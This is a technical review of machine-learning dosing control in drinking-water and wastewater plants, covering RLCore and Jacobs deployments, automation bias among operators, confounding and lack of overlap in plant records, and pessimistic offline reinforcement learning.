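The idea has since become a product. The two Whites and Alden Christianson founded a company, RLCore, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *Martha White on AI-Powered Water Systems* (2024). In June 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, software that runs on top of a plant's existing controls and adjusts setpoints while it learns. Operators set limits on what it can do and can override it at any time. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that RLTune first trains on a year or two of records, then keeps adapting to live data.

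RLCore says live deployments have improved chemical and energy consumption by 15–25%. For Drayton Valley's drinking water plant, RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports a smaller saving, a 13% cut in chemical costs, and says the average response time fell from 12 hours to one. It calls this a 95% improvement, but it is about 92%. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports a 13% cut in chemical use and a 15% reduction in water wasted during backwashing. Neither account explains how the savings were calculated. Both mention high water quality but give no turbidity or organic carbon figures to support it. RLCore's largest advertised saving, 47%, is for scrubber chemicals at the utility EPCOR, so it isn't evidence about drinking water.

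The company's comparison for backwashing has a better design. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* compares membranes controlled by its software with a second set at the same plant, which should remove most of the effect of changes in the river. Over ten months, the first set's permeability (how easily water passes through) went from below the second set's to above it. RLCore puts the gain at 25%. However, another automated agent was running on the second set until September, so for much of the trial the comparison wasn't with ordinary operation.

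These figures suggest that a learning controller can run on a real plant and may save chemicals. They don't show that continued learning produced the savings, because a frozen version of the same controller might have saved just as much. Alternating the two versions on the same river would show whether their savings differ.

RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gave WaterWorld an example of a problem that continued learning can't solve. Demand on the plant will rise during a big football game. The operator knows about the game, but the software gets no sign of it from live readings until demand has started to change. Rao said the operator stays in control because the world isn't ready for a fully autonomous algorithm. Martha White added that the software doesn't learn directly from what operators do when they take over, so they may have to step in again at the next game.

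### Testing a model that keeps changing

The main objection to a model that keeps learning on the live plant is that the version running is no longer the one engineers tested. A network that updates every ten seconds changes 8,640 times a day. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for continual learning but acknowledge that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before they switch it on.

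Advocates of continued learning argue that a frozen model eventually controls a system that nobody tested it on. Equipment wears, goals change, new situations arise, and the controller's own actions alter the conditions it faces. A fixed policy will then either perform worse or need a person to intervene, and both carry risks. For a waterworks, this means that a test on last year's river conditions may not show how the model will perform this year.

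The reply is right that test results go out of date, but its examples come from businesses where mistakes do little harm. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from completed trips and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. A bad match wastes a few minutes, and the company soon finds out. A bad dose at a waterworks can make people ill, and operators can't check for mistakes by counting the parasites in every litre.

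Behdin and colleagues limit their position to systems with a feedback signal that engineers can trust, and they acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt the learning. This is a concern at Drayton Valley, where sensors gradually get dirty. A model that keeps updating will learn to predict the dirty sensor's readings, and its measured error will stay low because its predictions are checked against that same sensor. A frozen model's forecasts would start to diverge from the readings, which might prompt someone to check the sensor.

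Some guarantees about a frozen model still hold when the river changes. Suppose engineers have confirmed that the model never sets a dose below 1 mg/L when turbidity is above 50 NTU. That stays true whatever happens upstream, although 1 mg/L may no longer be enough. If the model keeps learning, an update could break that guarantee unless the PLC enforces the minimum separately.

As a compromise between updating every few seconds and never updating, engineers could retrain the model each night, test the new version on recorded data from storms and other difficult periods, and only then give it control. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a way to adapt, though they would rather have the software set the timing of updates.

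The Alberta results fit this compromise reasonably well, since the frozen network predicted a full day well. But Janjua and colleagues also found days that differed sharply from those around them, such as 31 May 2022, when the turbidity of the incoming water followed a different pattern. Nightly retraining would be too slow for a day like that. Updating during the day might help, but the plant would then rely on an untested version of the model when the water was hardest to treat.

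## The case for keeping the model advisory

Nightly retraining and continuous updating both let software set the dose. In the cautious approach, a person sets it, or a conventional controller built on known chemistry does, using the learned model's output as one of its inputs. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, written by two engineers at Jacobs, describes the usual arrangement, in which software sends a recommended setpoint to an operator's phone and the operator accepts or declines it.

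A model may correctly predict trouble but be wrong about which dose would prevent it. If the model is advisory, an operator can heed its warning and still choose the dose by jar test, but software connected to the pump has to act on its own estimate of the dose's effect. Any kind of model can be advisory, even one that uses reinforcement learning. Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning for decision support in *Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection*.

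### A simulator for comparing aeration plans

Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, designed a model called CCSS-RS for this advisory role. They trained it on two years of records from Avedøre, a wastewater plant near Copenhagen that serves the equivalent of 350,000 people. In those records, 43% of the values are missing.

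An engineer gives the CCSS-RS model the plant's last 512 sets of readings, a forecast of outside conditions such as the incoming flow, and a plan for the controls. The model then predicts ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, dissolved oxygen and suspended solids over the next 1,000 time steps, or about 33 hours. A run takes 1.2 seconds, so the engineer can compare several plans before a shift.

The model's root-mean-square error, pooled across all five quantities, was 0.696 over 10,000 test periods. The error for ammonium, the plant's main compliance target, was 0.82 mg/L, compared with a normal range of 0.1 to 12 mg/L. Forecasts of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen were more accurate than assuming no change throughout the 33-hour forecast. Forecasts of nitrous oxide and suspended solids did not meet the researchers' standard for usefulness.

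The simulator's predictions go wrong when the engineer changes the plan. Bacteria need oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrate, so more air should normally mean less ammonium, but the simulator predicted the reverse. In one test period, raising the oxygen setpoint by 0.2 mg/L raised predicted ammonium by 1.38 mg/L after 300 steps, and lowering the setpoint by the same amount lowered predicted ammonium by 1.07 mg/L.

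Simethy and colleagues point out that Avedøre switches its air on and off, which can shift the balance between bacterial processes. A simpler possibility is that high setpoints in the records go with high ammonium because the plant's controls respond to ammonium. The comparison also seems to have held the blowers' airflow at its recorded values, since the paper lists airflow among the outside conditions, which were kept fixed. If so, the simulated plant got a higher oxygen target without the extra air needed to reach it.

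The researchers call such responses "learned associations, not causal guarantees". That is their main reason for presenting CCSS-RS as a screening aid, with an operator reviewing its results before anyone changes the plant. They also tested it at only one plant, and it doesn't model slow changes such as biofilm growth.

Using the model to screen plans can also mislead engineers. The researchers scored eight plans, mostly on predicted ammonium and nitrous oxide, and a plan with smoother setpoint changes came first. All three plans that reduced aeration ranked above the one the plant had followed, and all three that increased it ranked below. A controller acting on these scores would probably have reduced aeration. An engineer who reviews only the top of the list might do the same, unless they know enough about the bacteria to distrust the ranking. The model's low forecast errors don't show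 that the ranking is right, because they were measured on plans the plant had followed.

### Dosing from a reaction model

Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using jar tests instead of operators' judgments, partly because operators usually overlook mixing speed. They fitted a model of the coagulation reaction to tests on different raw waters under different operating conditions. The model predicts the quality of the settled water, and their dosing system looks for the settings that meet the standard at the lowest cost and carbon emissions.

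A model trained on jar tests is still machine learning, but in jar-test data a high dose isn't a sign of difficult water. In on-site evaluations, the system used 33.7% less coagulant and 81.4% less energy for flocculation. Jar tests are the right kind of evidence for such a large cut in coagulant, within the range of waters tested. The energy saving probably needs more checking at full scale, because mixing in a stirred jar is very different from the flow through a large tank.

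A conventional controller can also limit a learned model's influence on the plant. One deployment scheme proposed in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) lets a language model make at most one recommendation an hour and leaves the final setpoints to the PLC or another conventional controller. That controller ignores very small changes, limits how fast a setpoint can move and holds each setpoint for a minimum time.

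Suppose a drinking-water plant uses the Irish EPA's equation for its basic dose and lets a learned model correct it by up to 10%. If the equation gives 1.30 mg/L of aluminium, the dose would stay between 1.17 and 1.43 mg/L however wrong the model was. The limit has to be relative to the equation's dose, because if the model could cut the previous dose by 10% each hour, seven cuts in a row would leave 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the original. If nobody approves the corrections, this is closed-loop control, though with a tight limit on the model.

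### Half the disinfectant in Pima County

The largest saving reported for an advisory system comes from Agua Nueva, a wastewater plant in Pima County, Arizona, that treats about 25 million gallons a day. Its operators couldn't measure bacteria directly while dosing, so they aimed for enough leftover chlorine to be sure it would kill the bacteria. *Utilizing Intelligent O&M to Harness Machine Learning* (Registe and Rickermann, 2024) describes the Jacobs model that now advises them. The model estimates the risk of exceeding the bacteria limit from the dose, contact time, pH, temperature and other conditions, and recommends a dose that keeps the risk as close to zero as the records can establish.

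According to Wastewater Digest, operators cut disinfectant feed rates by 49%, followed the recommendations nearly 100% of the time and complied fully with the plant's permit. Jacobs' *Smarter, more efficient water operations and maintenance* (2025), a collection of 15 case studies, gives the same figures. All these accounts come from Jacobs staff. Jacobs sells the software and runs the plant, according to its case study *Predictive tools drive energy savings at Agua Nueva Water Reclamation Facility*.

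The company's figures for how often operators follow the advice vary. Registe and Rickermann put use at "over 70%" at both Agua Nueva and a plant in Wilmington, Delaware. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) reports that operators carried out 54% of all recommendations across eight plants. It gives 65% for an aeration model in Tucson, where Agua Nueva is, while Jacobs' case study of aeration there reports 90%.

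These numbers may cover different periods, and the 49% saving fits better with high use of the advice. If operators had followed only 70% of the advice and otherwise kept to their old doses, the doses they accepted would have had to be 70% lower than before to save 49% overall. Evidence from outside Jacobs may come from a Water Research Foundation study of machine-learning control of disinfection, which Carollo Engineers (2026) will lead with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts.

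### When followed advice closes the loop

If operators accept every recommendation, the plant's readings determine the dose just as they would with software at the pump. Let m(X) be the dose the model recommends from its readings, and h(X, U) the dose an operator would choose alone, knowing also some condition U that the model lacks. Let F be 1 when the operator follows the advice and 0 otherwise. The dose is then

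A = F × m(X) + (1 − F) × h(X, U)

If F is always 1, the second term is zero and the operator's knowledge of U has no effect on how the water is treated. The operator is a safeguard only if F tends to be 0 when the advice is wrong.

The adoption rate, the share of recommendations that operators follow, doesn't measure whether they catch the model's errors. Suppose a model makes eight recommendations a day, or 2,920 a year, and 29 of them are wrong. If operators decline 29 recommendations that year, the adoption rate is 99% whether they declined all the wrong ones or declined 29 good ones and followed all the wrong ones.

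When operators follow a model's advice, the results also enter its training data. At Spokane County's wastewater plant in Washington, Jacobs started with only a few months of records and then added what it calls a "machine learning feedback loop". As samples came back clean at lower doses, the model recommended still lower ones. Operators followed more than 80% of the recommendations, and the plant saved 10–15% on two chemicals while staying within its permit.

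That process works only if operators find out quickly when a dose was too low. In Wilmington, the laboratory takes one to three days to measure bacteria, while the software sends eight recommendations a day. Operators therefore receive 8 to 24 more recommendations before they learn how the first one turned out.

### What the operator still adds

Operators can reject an advisory model's recommendations, and some often do. In Woonsocket, Rhode Island, operators followed about 40% of the recommended doses for removing phosphorus. Jacobs expects that rate to rise after improvements to the plant, so some of the rejections were probably due to equipment limits rather than doubts about the dose.

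Operators also know things that are not in the model's data. When a shortage forced the Woodland Davis plant in California to switch from ferric chloride to alum, its dose model became obsolete, but everyone on shift knew which chemical was in use. In Spokane, staff had been using extra chemicals because of unexplained bacteria counts. A sampling campaign traced the problem to regrowth in the chlorine contact basins, which staff then cleaned by hand. A model trained on the earlier records could easily have learned to recommend more chlorine.

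Advice comes more slowly than automatic control, which gives people time to think about it. At Agua Nueva, according to Jacobs (2023), recommendations arrived during two daily meetings, and an operator who rejected one could send an engineer the reason. But if people accept a bad recommendation, it may stay in effect until the next meeting, while an automatic controller with a good sensor might correct the error in minutes.

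How long operators stay alert is less certain. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this bias in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

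Ten good suggestions were enough to produce that effect, and Agua Nueva's operators had almost two years of apparently good advice. They also have less to check it against than a radiologist, who can look at the image again, because operators can't see bacteria in a chlorine tank.

Warning people about automation bias doesn't seem to stop it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested whether seeing the automation fail would help. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an automatic alarm and fault-diagnosis system. Those who had seen the system miss faults during training later overlooked fewer problems themselves, but they were no better at rejecting a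 wrong diagnosis, which is more like a bad dose recommendation than a missed alarm is.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) links over-reliance to the long period when automation works properly before its first failure. If this holds at water treatment plants, operators will be checking the model least carefully when it makes its first serious mistake.

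The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Rejecting a model's recommendation at a water treatment plant can also take extra work, since the operator may need to run a jar test to have good grounds for doing so.

None of these experiments involved water operators, and results differ between settings. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, found that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it cites a study of dermatologists who relied on AI very little. Jacobs' overall rate of 54% suggests that many participants did not follow advice blindly.

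Wastewater Digest presents adoption rates that climb to 75% or 85% as a sign of growing trust, but growing automation bias could produce the same rise. To tell the two apart, a utility could have operators record the dose they would choose before they see the model's, as in shadow running. This would also help them keep up their manual skills. But it takes time, and utilities buy the software partly to save operators' time.

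### Storms and unstaffed hours

Waiting for a person does the most harm when the river changes quickly. At full capacity, K-water's Hwaseong plant treats about 10,800 cubic metres an hour. If the right dose changes suddenly, a five-minute delay affects about 900 cubic metres, and a 30-minute delay affects 5,400. With eight recommendations a day, as in Wilmington, the wait could be three hours, or 32,400 cubic metres. Liu, Liu and Dong (2026) note that ordinary feedback control reacts after the fact and may not be enough when water quality changes fast.

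A faster response helps only if the new dose is better than the old one, and models often have the least data on storms. Operators may also perform worse during storms. In theory, time pressure makes people rely more on automation, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence, and in some experiments people relied on it less. Better forecasts can reduce the delay without removing the operator. Wilmington's model uses weather-station data so that staff can prepare for a storm before the flow arrives.

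Keeping the model advisory is harder at small plants, because often nobody is there to advise. A plant with staff for eight hours each weekday is unattended for 128 of the week's 168 hours. An operator at home can approve a dose by phone but can't look at the floc or run a jar test, so the approval adds little. When the plant is unattended, the realistic alternative to a learned controller is a fixed dosing equation with an alarm. The equation may waste chemicals and handle unusual water badly, but engineers can work out in advance what dose it will give.

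## What plant records can show about a dose that was not given

The three views disagree first about how much a plant's records can show about doses that nobody gave. A model that copies operators needs little of this information, but one meant to improve on them needs a lot, because every improvement is a dose the operators would not have chosen for that water.

### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

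Imagine a plant with no noise and no faulty sensors. Let U be the organic load of the river, on a scale where it runs from 2 to 8 and averages 5. No instrument measures it, but operators judge it well from jar tests and the look of the floc. They set the dose, in mg/L, at

A = 10 + 2U

The settled turbidity, in NTU, is

Y = 1.0 + 0.3U − 0.1A

Each extra 1 mg/L of coagulant therefore lowers turbidity by 0.1 NTU, and each extra unit of organic load raises it by 0.3 NTU. Three typical days look like this:

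| Organic load U (not recorded) | Dose A (mg/L) | Turbidity Y (NTU) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 26 | 0.8 |

An engineer who has only the last two columns will find that turbidity rises with the dose. Since U = (A − 10)/2 on every day in the records,

Y = 1.0 + 0.3 × (A − 10)/2 − 0.1A = −0.5 + 0.05A

This line fits every record exactly, but its slope has the wrong sign. When the load is 5, software using the line to evaluate a dose cut from 20 to 15 mg/L would predict that turbidity will fall from 0.5 to 0.25 NTU. The cut would actually raise turbidity to 1.0 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 1.0 NTU.

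More records of the same kind would give the same line, and a test on held-back days would show no error at all. The organic load is a confounder, a condition that affects both the dose people choose and the water that results. The slope in the records is the true effect plus a bias:

−0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05

Here 0.5 is the extra organic load that goes with each extra 1 mg/L in the records.

The missing load would also impair a dose model trained at this plant, though less severely. If the model's inputs contained no information about U, it would always output the average dose of 20 mg/L. At a load of 8, the turbidity would then be 1.4 NTU instead of the 0.8 NTU that operators achieve.

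Skilled operators can also hide the coagulant's effect completely. If they had dosed at 5 + 3U, turbidity would have been 0.5 NTU every day, and the records would show no connection between dose and turbidity.

*Data-driven modeling techniques for prediction of settled water turbidity* (McKelvey, Abassi and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,527 daily records from 2011 to 2019 from an American plant that doses with ferric chloride. Its best linear model of settled turbidity kept the raw water's pH and turbidity, the temperature, the plant's flow and the river's conductance as inputs. The model dropped the coagulant dose, so it would predict the same turbidity with the dosing pump switched off. A neural network that included the dose had the lowest error, and the paper proposes using such a network to choose doses. But the low error doesn't show that the network predicts the effect of changing the dose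 correctly.

The same study reports how closely each input tracks the others, and those figures imply that the other inputs explain at most about 57% of the variation in dose. The rest could be arbitrary day-to-day differences, which would help an engineer estimate the effect of the dose. It could also be staff responding to organic carbon, which was not among the inputs. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the model and the second a reason to distrust it, but an engineer couldn't tell from these records which is correct.

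Confounding can also make coagulant look more effective than it is. *A Comprehensive Study of Drinking Water Coagulation with Aluminum Sulfate* (Alansari, 2021) presents records from a plant where settled turbidity fell as the alum dose rose. The water was warming over the same period, and settling tanks work better in warm water. Alansari concludes that it is hard to tell whether the dose, the temperature or both cleared the water. A controller trained on those records might overestimate the effect of alum and add too much.

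### Conditions missing from the records

An unmodelled covariate is a condition that affects the water but is missing from the model's inputs. It confounds the estimated effect of the dose only if it also influenced the dose, directly or through something operators noticed. Otherwise it adds error to the forecasts but does not bias the estimate. The same condition can therefore confound the estimate at one plant but not at another.

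| Missing condition | Effect on the water | Likely effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Alkalinity | Floc stops forming when it runs out | Confounds if staff test for it and adjust the alum |
| Algae | Can clog filters and raise the pH | Confounds if counts or warnings reach operators |
| Type of organic matter | Changes how much coagulant the water needs | Usually confounds, because jar tests respond to it |
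| Coagulant batch | Strength can differ between deliveries | Mostly adds error, unless staff notice weak floc and compensate |
| Upstream releases | Can change the river within hours | Confounds if someone phones ahead, otherwise adds error |
| Operators' own observations | Reflect conditions that no sensor records | Confounds whenever operators act on them |

Error without confounding is easier to detect, because confounding leaves the forecasts looking accurate. If operators at the imaginary plant had ignored the organic load and varied the dose for unrelated reasons, the fitted slope would be the correct −0.1, but the forecasts would be off by up to 0.9 NTU. Any test on held-back records would reveal that error.

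Dissolved organic carbon is the condition most often missing from plant records, and it is also one of the most important. Alansari ran jar tests on 1,632 combinations of water quality, dose and pH, using 16 synthetic waters. The concentration of dissolved organic carbon largely determined which doses and pH values worked, while the raw water's turbidity made little difference at the levels tested. Yet plants measure turbidity continuously, and McKelvey and colleagues chose it as their measure of performance partly because organic carbon needs laboratory analysis.

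Water Online (2024) describes a river plant where staff adjust the dose several times a day using total organic carbon, alkalinity and turbidity. Training a model on only that plant's doses and turbidity would recreate the situation at the imaginary plant, because the model would lack the carbon readings that staff used to choose the dose.

No statistical test on the records can confirm that the list of inputs is complete. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026), a guide for health researchers, says that observational data cannot prove there is no unobserved confounding, and that finding confounders generally takes expertise in the subject. At a waterworks, that means asking operators why they changed the dose. Alansari notes that historical records typically leave out these reasons.

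### Doses that nobody tried

Measuring every confounder would still not be enough if operators always gave the same dose to the same water. Estimating the effect of a dose also requires overlap, meaning that for any readings x, each dose a under consideration had some chance of being chosen:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) states the requirement that a dose have some chance of being chosen in a given kind of water, along with the assumption that no hidden condition drives the choice. In practice, a utility also needs enough hours at that dose, in that kind of water, to estimate what happened.

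Plant records often can't show how a dose used in one season would work in another, because the plant never gave that dose in the other season. In the Korean records behind *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants*, doses ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 in February and from 1.1 to 4.1 in August, in the paper's units. No August dose was as low as February's average of 0.7, so the records don't show what that dose would do to August's water.

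A flexible model still produces a prediction for a dose that was never given, and that prediction can be badly wrong. When the Korean researchers fitted polynomials without a penalty on complexity, the most complex ones explained over 97% of the variation in the training data, but their average error on test data was over 100%. Adding a penalty fixed this, and the researchers knew to add one because they had test records. For a dose that nobody has given, there are no test records to reveal such an error.

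An optimiser makes these mistakes more harmful because it searches for the best prediction, which is often an error in the plant's favour. This is known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose that five doses would all give 0.50 NTU, and that the prediction for each is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. The model is right on average. But in 31 cases out of 32, at least one of the five predictions will be too low, and the optimiser will pick it. The average prediction for the chosen dose is

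(31 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.60) / 32 ≈ 0.41 NTU

while the water comes out at 0.50.

Poor overlap makes the problem worse. Suppose operators often use a dose of 20 mg/L, which gives 0.50 NTU, and the model's prediction for it is off by 0.05 either way. They have seldom tried 12 mg/L, which would give 0.70 NTU, and the prediction for that dose is off by 0.30 either way. Half the time the model will predict 0.40 NTU for the lower dose, and the optimiser will choose it and get 0.70. The rest of the time the model will predict 1.00 NTU and the optimiser will stay at 20 mg/L, so the pessimistic errors never offset the optimistic ones. If the objective also rewards saving coagulant, the optimiser will favour low doses even more, and cautious operators have tried those least.

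### A 22% saving inferred from a model

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2024) made this kind of inference from an unusually large set of records in *Optimizing coagulant dosage using deep learning models with large-scale data*, published in *Chemosphere*. They trained a deep neural network on up to 2.6 million sets of readings, taken every minute for five years. The network predicted both the coagulant dose and the turbidity of the settled water, and they checked it against a physicochemical model.

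The researchers then used the model to look for savings. They searched for doses that would keep predicted turbidity below a guideline of 1.0 NTU, and they lowered the input dose by 5–20% to see how the prediction changed. They concluded that the plant could use about 22% less coagulant and save 21 million won a year, or roughly $15,000.

The same query can give a wrong answer at the imaginary plant. At an organic load of 8, operators give a dose of 26 mg/L. A 20% cut would lower it to 20.8 mg/L. At that dose the fitted line predicts 0.54 NTU, well within the guideline, but the true result is 1.32 NTU.

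A model can also make a dose cut look harmless because its forecasts barely depend on the dose. Settled turbidity changes slowly from minute to minute, so a network that receives recent turbidity readings can forecast well by repeating them. Such a network would forecast nearly the same turbidity however much the dose was reduced.

A 22% cut would be large, since Huang and colleagues put the savings from existing empirical models at no more than 10%, though the plant may have been overdosing. To support the cut from records, Kim and colleagues would need to show how often operators had already dosed 20% below their usual level in each kind of water, and why. They would also need evidence that organic carbon and alkalinity either were among the network's inputs or had not influenced the dose. Jar tests at the reduced doses could then check whether turbidity responds as the network predicts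 before anyone tries the cut on the plant.

An earlier paper on the same problem, *Comparing artificial and deep neural network models for prediction of coagulant amount*, used six years of records and stressed the value of large datasets for capturing rapid changes in the river. More data helps with rare water conditions, but it does not remove confounding, because each added year repeats the same pattern.

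Some later studies have used models at working plants rather than only querying them. Wang and colleagues reported their 28% cut from one such plant, but they compared two different years, so the cause is uncertain. *Optimizing multi barrier drinking water treatment* (2025) describes a learned simulator that guided treatment at two full-scale plants when the incoming water was poor, and the treated water stayed within its limit for organic pollution. That is better evidence than a query, but it doesn't show that the simulator correctly predicted the effect of each change. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage*, from June 2026, still proposes choosing doses by querying a model.

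One wastewater project allows a rare comparison between a saving predicted from records and one estimated after installation. In *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models*, an optimiser searched historical data for the smallest polymer dose that would keep dewatered sludge at 26–28% solids, and found that the dose could be cut by 2.6% on average. After the model went live in May 2023, polymer use per dry ton fell by an estimated 5%. The records correctly predicted a reduction, but a cut that small probably kept doses within the range operators had often used, so the result provides little evidence about cuts of 20%.

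### Adding the missing inputs

The obvious remedy is to measure the confounders missing from the model. An encouraging example from medicine is *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, which used intensive-care records to estimate whether giving albumin to patients with sepsis affects their survival. As the researchers adjusted for more confounders, chosen with expert knowledge, their estimate came to match the results of randomised trials. They could also tell from the trials when they had adjusted for enough. A waterworks would need jar tests or plant trials to make the same check.

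Adding inputs to a model removes the bias caused by omitting the conditions they measure, but it can expose a lack of overlap, meaning that the records don't include different doses under the same conditions. Even if the imaginary plant had a perfect sensor for organic load, every day with a load of 5 would still have a dose of 20 mg/L. Its records, like those of operators who always follow a dosing equation, would contain no evidence of what another dose would do at that load.

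More sophisticated methods have the same limit. Double machine learning trains one model to predict the dose from the readings and another to predict the turbidity, then tests whether the two models' errors are correlated. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) applied it to a factory's decisions about reworking products, where a naive comparison would be confounded. The method handles complicated relationships among measured conditions. But if operators changed the dose in response to something unmeasured, it will attribute the effect of that condition to the coagulant.

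*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes a way to account for an unmeasured condition. If the outcomes at each dose come from several kinds of water, an algorithm can sometimes separate them by kind and estimate the dose's effect on each. This works only if the records meet certain conditions. It would fail at the imaginary plant because each dose occurs with only one organic load, so there is no mixture to separate.

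Researchers have begun to apply causal methods to treatment plants, but neither of two recent examples tests what happens when software changes a coagulant dose. *Knowledge infused hierarchical causal inference framework*, from July 2026, studied what makes sludge settle well in three parallel processes at a large wastewater plant. In *Causal direct drivers of greenhouse gas emissions*, Ren combined machine learning and causal inference to study emissions from 40,722 wastewater plants.

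### Accidental experiments and jar tests

Plant records sometimes contain accidental experiments. An instrumental variable is something that changes the dose, has no connection with the hidden condition, and affects the water only through the dose. Suppose two crews at the imaginary plant see the same mix of water, but one always adds an extra 2 mg/L to be safe. Its average turbidity is 0.2 NTU lower. Dividing one difference by the other gives

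−0.2 / 2 = −0.1 NTU per mg/L

which is the true effect, even though nobody measured the organic load.

The tutorial *Frameworks for estimating causal effects in observational settings* compares this approach with adjusting for measured confounders and explains what happens when each method's assumptions fail. If managers in the example call in the cautious crew for difficult water, so that its average load is 1 unit higher, the difference in dose becomes 4 mg/L and the difference in turbidity only −0.1 NTU. The estimated effect shrinks to −0.025 NTU per mg/L, a quarter of its true size. Even a valid comparison covers only the variation that occurred, so a 2 mg/L difference between crews is little evidence of what a 6 mg/L cut would do. Deliberately varying the dose would make a more dependable instrument, but it means experimenting on the live plant.

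Jar tests already vary the dose deliberately without affecting the public's water. Alansari trained a neural network on the results from 14 of the synthetic waters, tuned it on another, and tested it on the last. The network explained 88% of the variation in turbidity removal. Simpler regression models explained 41–64%, so the choice of model matters even when the data come from good experiments.

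The network also predicted filtered turbidity at nine full-scale plants in North Carolina. In the 13 cases within the range of its training data, it predicted the percentage of turbidity removed to within 1.4 points, but a fixed guess of 99% would have been within 1 point in 12 of the 13. Small errors also matter when removal is close to 100%. At one plant with raw water at 41 NTU, the predicted removal of 99.1% would leave 0.37 NTU, while the actual 99.8% left about 0.08 NTU.

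The network did much worse outside its training range. Alansari reports an error of 99 percentage points for a plant with raw water at 260 NTU. The table gives the predicted removal as 0.87%, which may be a slip for 87%, but other errors outside the range reached 16 points. Alansari calls the exercise a rudimentary evaluation and says a proper one would require 17 jar tests on each plant's water. The plants' records aren't enough for a proper evaluation because they show only the doses the plants used.

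McKelvey and colleagues prefer full-scale records because water mixes and settles differently in a jar than in a large tank. Alansari found that the turbidity of settled water in the jars did not match the full-scale plants, but turbidity after a small granular filter did. The choice of measurement may explain some of the disagreement about whether jar tests scale up.

Plant records and jar tests work better together, because jar tests measure the effect of the dose while plant records show the state of the water. Suppose jar tests establish that 1 mg/L of coagulant lowers turbidity by 0.1 NTU. When the imaginary plant records 0.5 NTU at 20 mg/L, an engineer can work out that the same water would have 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 NTU without coagulant. At 15 mg/L it would have 2.5 − 0.1 × 15 = 1.0 NTU, which is correct. This method fails if the river changes before the turbidity reading arrives,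 or if the effect of the dose differs between kinds of water and the jar tests covered only some of them.

### Chemistry and pessimism as safeguards

Engineers can also build known chemistry into a model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge embedding and interpretable machine learning optimize comprehensive benefits for water treatment*, combined process knowledge with machine learning to control coagulation. The simplest way to build in chemistry is to constrain the model so that more coagulant can never raise the predicted turbidity.

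At the imaginary plant, a sign constraint would rule out the upward slope, and the best remaining fit would be a flat line at 0.5 NTU. The model would then predict that cutting the dose has no effect, instead of predicting that it improves the water. An optimiser set to minimise coagulant use would still lower the dose as far as its limits allowed. The constraint rules out an absurd prediction but doesn't show how large the effect is. The constraint can also be wrong, because extra alum does raise turbidity once the alkalinity has run out.

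A more realistic constraint accounts for both underdosing and overdosing. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) corrects a controller's choices in chemical plants using a learned function that is convex in the action, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. For coagulation, this shape would rule out false dips at untried doses. The records would still determine where the bottom lies, and confounded records would put it at the wrong dose.

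Offline reinforcement learning is a more general way to choose actions from records. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines it as learning a policy from a fixed set of past states, actions and results, without trying anything on the plant. The software can do more than copy the operators. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains that the software can join fragments of recorded operations into a better sequence, but can't learn operations that are absent from the data.

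*HOFLON* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as estimating the value of combinations of state and action that never occurred in the records. Several methods respond with deliberate pessimism. Conservative Q-learning, one of the best known, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, by minimising

½ × E[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α × (E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)])

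The first term fits the recorded results. The second lowers the estimates for all possible actions a′ and raises them for the actions operators took, so untried actions end up with low estimates. α sets the strength of this effect.

A pessimistic method is a good defence against the optimiser's curse. In the earlier case, it would add 0.30 NTU to the predicted turbidity for the seldom-tried dose of 12 mg/L, but only 0.05 NTU for the familiar 20 mg/L. Even when the raw prediction for 12 mg/L was 0.40 NTU, it would count as 0.70 NTU, and the software would stay with 20 mg/L.

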